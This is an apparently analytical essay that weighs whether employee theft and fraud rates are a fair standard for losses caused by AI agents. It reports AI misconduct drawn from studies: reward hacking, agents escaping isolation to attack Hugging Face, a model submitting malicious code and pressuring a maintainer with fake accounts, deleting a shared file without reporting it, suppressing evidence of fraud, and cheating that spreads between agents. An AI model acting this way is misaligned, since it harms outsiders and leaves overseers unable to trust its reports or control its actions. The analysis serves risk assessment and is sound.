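Cornwell and Watkins estimate that businesses in England and Wales spent £4.2 billion preparing for and preventing fraud in the year to March 2024, which looks excessive at first beside the £0.8 billion that the fraud itself cost them. The spending included £1.3 billion for staff to monitor and investigate risks, £1.2 billion for training and £0.8 billion for software.

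But the theory is about whether the last pound spent on prevention saves at least a pound in losses, so total spending can be correct even when it exceeds the remaining loss. The employer in the first example is right to spend $230,000 even though it still loses $100,000. Cornwell and Watkins point out that nobody knows what businesses would lose without prevention.

We can instead ask what that unknown loss would be if businesses were spending the right amount and the earlier formula applied:

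£0.8 billion × e^(4.2/0.8) = about £150 billion

The answer changes greatly if businesses miss some of their losses. If they notice only a fifth, the true remaining loss is £4 billion, and the loss without prevention would be £4 billion × e^(4.2/4), or about £11 billion. This range is too wide to tell from the UK figures whether businesses spend too much or too little on prevention. The figures also cover fraud by anyone, not just employees, so they don't measure the cost of controlling employees.

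To find the best level, an employer needs to know how much it loses and how much another pound spent on checking would save. Many probably don't even know how much they lose. Retail executives mostly guess at what causes their shrinkage, and the UK government assumes a loss rate for the spending and income it hasn't examined.

Organizations' responses to fraud also suggest that many hadn't worked out the best level beforehand. In the cases ACFE collected for its 2026 report, 80 percent of victims changed their controls after the fraud. More than half of the frauds happened because a control was missing or someone overrode it. An employer that had correctly decided a control wasn't worth its cost would have no reason to add that control after a loss it had expected.

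Changing controls after a fraud can still be sensible, because the fraud may reveal a weakness that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. ACFE also doesn't compare these organizations with ones that had no fraud, some of which must have changed their controls too. The 80 percent figure is therefore only moderate evidence that losses persist because of ignorance and habit.

Embarrassment probably also allows some losses to continue. Among victims that didn't report the fraud to the police, 35 percent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason, and 51 percent said internal discipline was enough. Keeping quiet may save the victim money, but it helps the thief find another job and steal from the next employer.

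### Who bears a tolerated loss

Tolerating a loss is different from permitting the acts that cause it. The employer that accepts $100,000 of theft rather than look harder may still dismiss anyone it catches taking $100. In ACFE's cases, employers fired 68 percent of the perpetrators. An employer that tolerates some undetected theft by employees hasn't agreed to accept the same amount from others, including AI agents.

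The cheapest level of loss also depends on whose losses the employer counts. Suppose that each dollar the employer loses in the first example also costs its customers a dollar. If the employer counts only its own losses, it will still spend $230,000 on prevention, and it and its customers will each lose $100,000. If it counts both, the best amount to spend is $300,000, which reduces the loss to $50,000 each. If customers bore the whole loss and couldn't complain or leave, the employer would have no financial reason to prevent any of it.

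Employers can also pass a loss on to honest staff. Rasmusen (1992) quotes an adviser whose clients sometimes say they prefer to accept the existing rate of theft and recover the money by giving nobody a raise. The policy may cost the employer nothing, but employees who never stole also go without a raise.

Becker's own calculation counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. If thieves gained 40 cents for each dollar the employer in the first example lost, and the employer counted that gain, it would stop reducing theft at $167,000 instead of $100,000. *Crime and Punishment* (McDonald 1987) develops a version of Becker's theory in which the weights on victims, offenders and everyone else can vary. Someone must choose those weights before the theory can be used to find the cheapest level of enforcement.

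Even a calculation that includes everyone's losses may not settle what is acceptable. In the 1980s, operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania regularly slept in the control room. Dickens and colleagues cite reports that the plant would be closed for more than 20 months and that replacement power cost its owners about $14 million a month, or at least $280 million in total. Preventing the sleeping would surely have been cheaper. But people living nearby could reasonably have objected even if prevention had cost more, because they bore a risk of serious harm without agreeing to it.

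## Putting AI agents and employees on the same scale

Studies of employees mostly report losses as a share of revenue or paid hours, or the percentage of people who misbehave, while studies of AI agents mostly report how often the agents cheat on tasks that researchers designed to tempt them. Converting a test result into a yearly loss requires knowing how often ordinary work offers a similar temptation and how much each incident costs, and both figures are usually guesses. For a model that cheats on 4.1 percent of tempting tasks, guesses that seem reasonable put the loss anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent of the value of its work.

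### How often AI agents cheat in tests

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means reward hacking, or passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

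The rates differ enormously between models, including models from the same company:

| Model | Percent of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 |

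The individual rates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average over scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. An AI agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating far more than 4 percent of the time.

Other tests give very different rates. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one set of tasks. It also reports that the coding company Cursor judged 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on a coding test to be retrieved rather than worked out. If half the runs succeeded, those retrieved solutions would make up about 32 percent of all runs.

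Researchers also miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI model to look for it and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its counts show what its review tool detected, not how a model behaves in general.

### What changes when AI agents work in groups

AI agents can copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 AI agents. Of the agents that learned work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to see. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

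The habit also carried over to a different problem. Among AI agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Restaurant servers seem to influence one another's thefts too, but cheating could spread much faster among AI agents if they all read the same record of past work.

Groups can also behave worse when there is no cheater to copy. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents with different roles. Ten tasks were to write business proposals in situations where US regulators had taken action against real companies. The other two were to build software, such as a news recommendation system that would get more views if it promoted misinformation. On average, the teams did better on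 the business goals and worse on ethics.

In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single AI agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and suggested financial health programs instead. A team of agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

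Single AI agents scored higher on ethics than teams of agents, partly because they refused tasks more often and a refusal earns a perfect score. Excluding refusals reduced the average gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. AI graders produced these scores, but people who rated 74 of the proposals also found a gap. The teams split the work into narrow parts, and some agents stopped emailing colleagues that raised ethical concerns.

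The researchers claim only that the gap exists in some realistic scenarios, and it was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. Their "ethics" score also measures how well each proposal follows Anthropic's published principles for its models, and nobody has scored ordinary employees that way.

An employer's loss figures might not include this kind of misconduct. The lending plan would make money for the bank at the borrowers' expense, so it would look like a gain unless a regulator intervened. The lender Countrywide Financial had to pay $335 million over a similar strategy.

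### Severe incidents and the choice of denominator

Average cheating rates give little information about rare, severe acts, which could make up most of the total loss, as they do with employee fraud. Two incidents in July 2026 were unusually serious.

In the first, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The ones that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

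OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, so the 700 involved would be 3.5 percent of the total if there were 20,000 agents, or 0.8 percent if there were 90,000. But because the 700 acted together, they might be counted as a single incident in a security report, while they would be counted as 700 offenders in a survey of misconduct.

The second incident happened during AISI's own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did this in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, with a margin of error from about 11 to 35 percent. If both counts cover the same runs, the other models did this in one of 79.

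In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. The AI agents had internet access, and the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were turned off for them.

The rate of such incidents depends heavily on which runs are in the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into outside organizations' systems without authorization. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four cases at that level of severity, a rate of one in 120 million.

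A company with 100,000 tasks a year would expect about two such incidents a year at the first rate, and one every 1,200 years at the second. Neither rate fits ordinary office work, because all four cases happened in cybersecurity tests where Claude was wrongly told it was in a simulation without internet access, and many of the 481 million transcripts probably included no opportunity for a break-in.

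### Converting a cheating rate into a yearly loss

For routine cheating, a simple formula gives the expected loss:

yearly loss = *N* × *t* × *c* × *v*

- *N* is the number of tasks per year.
- *t* is the share of those tasks that offer a temptation like the ones in the test.
- *c* is the cheating rate on such tasks.
- *v* is the average loss per incident.

Suppose a company gives AI agents 100,000 tasks a year, and each task adds $20 of value, for a total output of $2 million. If 1 percent of the tasks are tempting, the AI agents cheat on 4.1 percent of those, and each incident costs $500, the loss is

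100,000 × 0.01 × 0.041 × $500 = 41 × $500 = $20,500

That is 1 percent of output, about the same as the middle estimate for employee theft, fraud and malicious security incidents. The 1 percent and the $500 are invented, so the match isn't evidence of how AI agents compare with employees.

The number of tasks drops out when the loss is a share of output. What matters is how much an incident costs compared with the value of a task, which in this example is 25 times as much. The table keeps that ratio and shows the loss as a percentage of output:

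| Share of tasks that tempt | Cheating rate of 0.8% | Cheating rate of 4.1% | Cheating rate of 62.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 10 | 157 |

In the bottom right cell, the AI agents would destroy more value than they produced. Even in the middle cell, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 0.3 to 2 percent of output.

A company can estimate *t* by reviewing a random sample of its tasks for shortcuts that would pass its checks. If reviewers find 5 in 500 tasks, the estimate is 1 percent, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. Detecting actual cheating takes a much larger sample. In the example, only one task in about 2,400 involves cheating, so reviewers who examined 1,000 finished tasks would have a two-thirds chance of finding none.

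The formula also leaves out misconduct on the other 99 percent of tasks. If AI agents misbehaved on one in 2,000 of those tasks, the number of incidents would more than double.

The loss per incident is even harder to estimate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 41 percent as negligible, 38 percent as minor, 17 percent as significant and 3.4 percent as severe. If these cost $0, $100, $5,000 and $100,000 each, the average would be about $4,300, and the severe cases would account for 79 percent of it. Using $4,300 instead of $500 would raise the company's loss from 1 percent of output to almost 9 percent. But people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so this mix could be worse than a typical company sees.

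Reviewing the work reduces the loss but also costs money. If reviews catch 80 percent of the cheats before they do damage, the remaining loss falls to $4,100. If each task costs 10 cents to review, the company spends $10,000 on reviews, which brings the agency cost to $14,100, or 0.7 percent of output.

The loss could rise again if AI agents copy cheating they have seen. If half of the tempting tasks went to agents that had just seen a cheat accepted, and 94 percent of those agents cheated, as in Vaid's experiments, the average cheating rate would rise from 4.1 to 49 percent. Vaid used different tasks and models from Gray Swan, so this only illustrates how much the estimate can depend on assuming that runs are independent.

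### Why the figures still don't match

Employee loss rates reflect ordinary workplace controls, while tests of AI agents often leave out the controls a company would use. Results from such tests are therefore more comparable to what employees would do if nobody checked, which the studies of monitoring and job security didn't measure.

AI agents may also behave differently if they notice they are being tested. AISI could not rule this out after testing whether models would sabotage safety research. Models might behave better because they expect someone to review the run, or worse because they think nothing in the test is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations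 where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Employee surveys count people, which can make similar conduct look very different. In Clark and Hollinger's survey, the 6.6 percent of shop staff who admitted taking merchandise accounted for roughly one theft for every 250 person-days worked by all shop staff. An AI agent that handled 10,000 tasks a year and cheated on one in 2,400 would have a 98 percent chance of cheating at least once in the year. Comparing that with the 6.6 percent would be misleading, since the agent may do the work of many people. If it handled only one task, its chance of cheating would be 0.04 percent.

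Both sets of figures also mix errors with deliberate acts, but in different proportions. An employee who deleted another team's file to free up space would probably count as careless, but the same act by an AI agent counts as cheating in Gray Swan's test. An outsider can also deceive an AI agent that has access to company systems, and the agent's cheating rate may not show how likely this is. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the hardest to trick with instructions hidden in material they read.

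### Giving people and AI agents the same temptation

An experiment could avoid several of these problems by giving hired programmers and AI agents the same coding tasks, each with a planted shortcut that passes the checks without solving the problem. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) already plants detectable shortcuts in tasks for AI agents, so software can identify cheating without relying on a reviewer's judgment. If 8 percent of people and 4 percent of AI agents would cheat, the experiment would need about 550 participants in each group, each doing one task, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

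Existing results for people and AI agents are not directly comparable. About 25 percent of the players in Höglinger and Jann's die game cheated, as did 33 percent of Vaid's AI agents in the first round. But the players could privately claim $2, while the AI agents were trying to get their work accepted. Even if the tasks were identical, the stakes would differ, because a programmer can lose pay or a reputation.

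The main advantage of a shared test is that a company would no longer need to know how many of its tasks are tempting. If people and AI agents would do the same work, *N* and *t* are the same for both and cancel out:

AI loss / employee loss = (*c* for AI × *v* for AI) / (*c* for people × *v* for people)

If AI agents cheated half as often as people but each incident cost three times as much, they would cause 1.5 times as much loss. The company could multiply its own measured employee losses by 1.5 to estimate its losses from AI agents, as long as the difference seen in the experiment also held under its normal controls.

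## Judging whether employee losses are a fair standard for AI

Suppose a company found that its employees and its AI agents caused the same loss on the same work. It would still have to decide whether that loss is acceptable from AI. The argument that it is has four steps:

1. Organizations function even though their staff partly pursue their own interests.
2. The resulting loss is only a few percent of output.
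3. AI agents with similar faults would cause a similar loss.
4. Organizations can therefore tolerate those faults in AI agents.

For private employers in rich countries, the evidence supports the first two steps reasonably well. The third step assumes that whatever limits the losses employees cause would also work on AI agents. The fourth assumes that if employers tolerate a loss caused by staff, they and everyone else should accept the same loss from AI.

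### Who defends the comparison

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints, at the expense of what people want. Investors, for example, would be surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. People would gradually lose control over society's direction. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on agency problems.

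Hanson finds it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to activity. Suppose a firm produces $100 million a year and loses 3 percent, which leaves $97 million. If AI agents double production and the firm still loses 3 percent, it keeps $194 million. Losses would have to exceed 51.5 percent of output for the firm to be worse off than without AI.

According to Hanson, researchers have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier, and when agents are harder to replace or can coordinate more easily. They haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Most models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who would not obviously be worse off choosing smarter advisers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should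 have to explain why.

His own list includes reasons to expect both smaller and larger losses from AI than from employees. A company can easily replace one AI model with another, which should reduce losses. But the 700 AI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face coordinated on a scale that dishonest employees rarely could.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason for confidence. It argues that existing safeguards, from financial controls to safety regulations, provide several layers of protection against misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. If a robot told to buy paperclips quickly broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners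 would shut it down and redesign it.

Organizations control staff in ways similar to those proposed for AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that junior employees have too little authority to redirect a corporation to their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving AI systems only the access they need for a task. They think control is enough even if the AI isn't aligned, but AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this.

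Hanson argues that losses to AI probably won't grow out of proportion, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations can contain them. None of these defenders says that losing a few percent to AI would be acceptable, so anyone who uses employee losses as a standard has to defend the fourth step separately.

### What the economic models leave out

Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. This rules out cases where an AI agent surprises its owner, for example by creating fake accounts to pressure a stranger. The losses in these models are modest partly because of this assumption, so they are weak evidence about harm that nobody foresaw.

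Economists have published very few models in which the agent is more capable than the principal. Those few reportedly don't show much larger losses, but small changes in assumptions can greatly change results in this field, so a handful of models can't settle the question. The standard models also assume that courts enforce contracts. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong objects that Hanson's argument relies on institutions being able to detect and punish abuses by AI agents.

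Hanson and Christiano could both be right, because agency losses don't include what an agent later does with its gains. Suppose AI agents that manage investments divert 1 percent of the returns for their own use. The owners might consider that a normal cost of delegation. If the agents later use the money to gain political influence, the harm could be far greater than the lost returns, but no measure of how well they managed the investments would include it.

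The economic framework can still be useful for studying AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined several ideas that AI researchers now use to describe scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. But loss rates measured in human employees may not apply to AI agents, even if these concepts do.

### Penalties and pay that may not work on AI

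*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot and a person, each rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't mention vases. The person walks around it, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either.

An employee knows that a contract has implied terms. Breaking a vase at work, for example, could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that nobody can write a complete contract for an employee or a complete reward for an AI system, because designers can't foresee every situation. Laws and social norms fill the gaps for people, and researchers would have to find a way for AI systems to draw on them too.

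Employee loss rates reflect the pressures employees are under, including legal penalties, incentive pay and the threat of dismissal. At an Italian bank, for example, absence among new staff more than doubled once their jobs were secure. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents can't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that incentive pay has no effect on an AI agent, which leaves human review and built-in limits as the means of control.

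One reply is that an employer doesn't need to frighten an AI agent to improve its behavior. Much of the fall in absence among Chicago's teachers came from changes in who was teaching. Similarly, a company can replace a model that cheats often with one that cheats rarely, and developers can retrain a model. Today's models also know far more about social norms than the robot in the example, although the Claude Mythos 5 simulations suggest that a model can recognize an act as harmful and still do it.

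This reply is a good reason to think that AI losses can be low, but it doesn't show that they will match employee losses. A company can't infer how well retraining works from how well penalties limit theft by clerks, so it has to measure its AI agents under the controls it will use.

### Cheaper checks should mean smaller losses

In the simple model of why employers tolerate theft, if checks work twice as well, only half as much loss is worth tolerating. If AI agents are cheaper to check than people, a company that accepts the same loss from both is probably checking the AI agents too little.

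Checking AI agents may cost less than checking employees. A company can record every action an agent takes, run the same task twice, and plant fake invoices among real ones, without the loss of goodwill that internet monitoring seems to cause among staff.

But checking can become harder as AI agents do more. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person must approve every action, they tend to approve without really checking, or a less careful competitor wins. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI labor may become too fast, extensive and complex for people to supervise closely. Companies can save on reviews by giving AI agents wider powers, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that this raises the residual loss.

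The right standard therefore depends on the task. Software can compare an invoice with an order and a delivery record for almost nothing, so a company should expect fewer bad payments from an AI agent than it used to accept from clerks. If checking a legal opinion takes as long as writing it, even the human loss rate may be hard to reach, and the company may be better off not delegating the work.

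### What an average and a trial can miss

Few owners would consider losing 3 percent of their company's output every year as tolerable as a 3 percent chance each year of losing all of it. The average loss is the same, but a company can plan for the steady loss, while the other risk carries a 26 percent chance of losing all output at least once within ten years.

Losses to employees are also heavy-tailed, with a few far larger than the rest, so employers already face some risk of disaster. They limit it by restricting what each person can sign or spend, and they can restrict AI agents in the same way. But AI agents may still differ from staff, because copies of one model can fail together and act before anyone can intervene. Their goals may also not be limited the way a person's are, and they may have no colleagues who would report them.

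Starting with less important work helps, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but success in a trial is weak evidence about rare failures. If an AI agent handles 10,000 small invoices without a serious failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At 100,000 invoices a year, that would mean 30 serious failures.

An AI agent may also behave well only during the trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an important but ordinary engineering problem, partly because developers can examine the inside of a model. An employer can't do that with a new hire, but it helps only if developers can understand what they find.

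Average accuracy also doesn't show whether an AI agent's mistakes are scattered or concentrated in one kind of task. Two agents might each handle 99 percent of invoices correctly, but one makes occasional mistakes of all kinds while the other fails on every invoice in a foreign currency. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors suggest measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

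### When other people bear the loss

Employers have less reason to control AI agents that benefit them at someone else's expense than to control staff who steal from them. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models as AI agents that were supposed to maximize a company's profit. In most cases, the agents suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect the company. This would not appear as a loss in the company's accounts, and neither would the lending plan that a team of AI agents proposed.

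In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a business owner, Bob, who can buy an AI system that will make his struggling company thrive. He buys it, even though he suspects that AI systems will control everything within a few hundred years if enough businesses do the same. The deal serves both his goals and the AI system's, but people outside it lose.

A similar problem can arise from small risks. Suppose 1,000 companies each gain $50,000 a year by using AI agents, and each adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost them $1 billion in total. Each company adds $100,000 to the expected yearly loss but bears only $100 of that. Each gains from its own use of AI agents, but together they gain $50 million a year and expect to lose $100 million.

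Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds this problem into a model of a whole economy. An AI agent divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing tests without solving the real problem. It values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorized task. If we hold the profit from useful work constant at *k* per unit, the AI agent diverts

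*b* = ψ / (*m* × *k*) − *b*₀

- *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster.
- ψ measures how much the AI agent values its score.
- *b*₀ determines how quickly extra diversion becomes less rewarding.

With ψ = 2, *k* = 0.1 and *b*₀ = 10, the AI agent diverts 10 units if there is no risk of disaster. A 20 percent chance of losing half of all output lowers *m* to 0.9 and raises diversion to 12.2 units, because useful work becomes less rewarding while the score is worth as much as before. Diversion also makes a disaster more likely, which can lead to still more diversion.

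In the full model, however, prices discourage further diversion, because the remaining useful work becomes more valuable as AI agents divert more capacity. Pinter asked AI models for plausible inputs, and their central estimates imply little diversion for now. Those estimates are guesses, so the economic model is better evidence of how the problem could arise than of its size.

Harm to outsiders isn't unique to AI, since employees cause it too, as when absent teachers harm their pupils. The law can make companies pay for the harm they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies in many industries competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They think such regulation works well for cars, where people can usually trace an accident to its cause, and much less well for social media. Regulators also need to hear about incidents, and the Institute for Law & AI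 warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the EU's reporting duty has important limits.

Liability can't easily deal with the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because both depend on people's work. Consumers can buy what they want because they earn wages, and governments that need taxpayers and soldiers have reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI replaced most human work, that dependence would weaken. AI agents could then contribute to serious harm to everyone, even if each one did exactly what its employer asked and caused the employer no loss.

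*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and notes that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. They also depend on AI replacing people on a very large scale, so a single company can't use them to decide whether to automate its invoices. But they show why a loss rate measured inside companies isn't enough to determine what a society should accept.

### Who gains from wasted effort

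An employee who takes an extra break gets some rest, but an AI agent that spends an hour finding a way to pass a test may benefit nobody, unless AI systems have interests that count morally. The same loss to an employer could therefore be worse for society when AI causes it.

The seller of the AI service may still gain from the customer's loss. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) argues that charging for computation gives sellers a poor incentive, because the customer can't see how much computation was necessary. If unnecessary work adds $1 to the bill and costs the seller 40 cents to run, the customer loses $1 and the seller gains 60 cents. This conflict of interest is between two companies, and a fixed price per finished task would remove much of it.

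Wasted computation may also cost little. If computing costs equal 10 percent of the value of the work, an AI agent that wastes 30 percent of its computation loses 3 percent of that value. A manager could reasonably ignore that loss, even if they would dismiss an employee for idling almost a third of the time.

### Four other standards, applied to invoices

Suppose a company pays 100,000 invoices a year, worth $50 million in total, and is considering replacing its clerks with an AI agent. It could also add two checks. Software costing $30,000 a year would match each invoice to an order and a delivery. The company would limit the payment account to one day's payments, or $200,000, which would cost $5,000 in staff time. All the figures are invented.

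| Per year | Clerks | AI agent | AI agent with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | $500,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| New checks | $0 | $0 | $35,000 |
| Routine wrong payments | $100,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Largest possible failure | $500,000 | $4,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of that failure | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| **Expected total cost** | **$610,000** | **$290,000** | **$197,000** |

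**No worse than the person replaced.** The clerks' expected loss is $110,000: $100,000 in routine losses plus 2 percent of $500,000. The AI agent's is $190,000, so it fails this standard. With both checks, its expected loss falls to $62,000, and it passes. But if the checks also cut the clerks' routine losses by 60 percent, the clerks' expected loss would be $44,000, and the AI agent would fail again. The company has to decide whether to compare the AI agent with the clerks as they work now or with the clerks working under the same checks. Aviation regulators have taken a related approach, holding AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

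The **as low as reasonably practicable** standard comes from British safety law and requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Matching invoices costs $30,000 and saves $90,000, and limiting the account costs $5,000 and saves $38,000, so the company must do both. Having a person review every invoice would cost $300,000 and could save at most the remaining $62,000, so it probably isn't required. The clerks' record doesn't matter under this standard, so an AI agent that lost half as much as they did would still fail if the company had skipped a cheap check.

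If the company sets a worst-case standard that no single failure may cost more than $250,000, the AI agent passes only with the account limit, and the clerks fail. The company can apply this cap without knowing how likely a disaster is, but the cap doesn't account for routine losses.

**Net benefit after losses.** The AI agent passes this standard even without the new checks, because it saves $320,000 a year compared with the clerks. That result assumes a 1 percent chance of a $4 million failure, which is a guess. At 10 percent, the AI agent would cost $650,000 a year, more than the clerks. The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If the AI agent wrongly rejected 2,000 valid invoices that clerks would have paid, and each rejection cost the supplier $200, counting that $400,000 in harm would turn the $320,000 gain into an $80,000 loss.

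A sensible company would combine these standards. It could set the cap first, add every check that clearly saves more than it costs, and then ask whether the AI agent is still worth using once suppliers' losses are included. If the agent still loses more than the clerks did, that would be a useful warning that the company may have overlooked a cheap fix.

### Where the human figure helps and where it fails

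Employee losses are a good argument against requiring that AI agents never misbehave. A company that rejected the AI agent because it might make a wrong payment would still be employing clerks who lose $110,000 a year. The comparison works best for frequent, small mistakes that the company can reverse and whose losses it bears itself, provided it measures employees and AI agents under the same controls.

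Even then, the company should use its own losses on that task instead of the 3 percent average for all employers. More than half of that average is idle time, which the $5 cost of processing an invoice by hand already includes. Allowing the AI agent to lose another 3 percent would count that idle time twice.

Losses caused by employees are a poor standard for AI when the harm is irreversible or falls on people who didn't agree to the risk, or when no employee has done the same work. For example, if an AI agent can renegotiate terms with all 5,000 of a company's suppliers overnight, the company has no employee record from which to estimate how much could go wrong.
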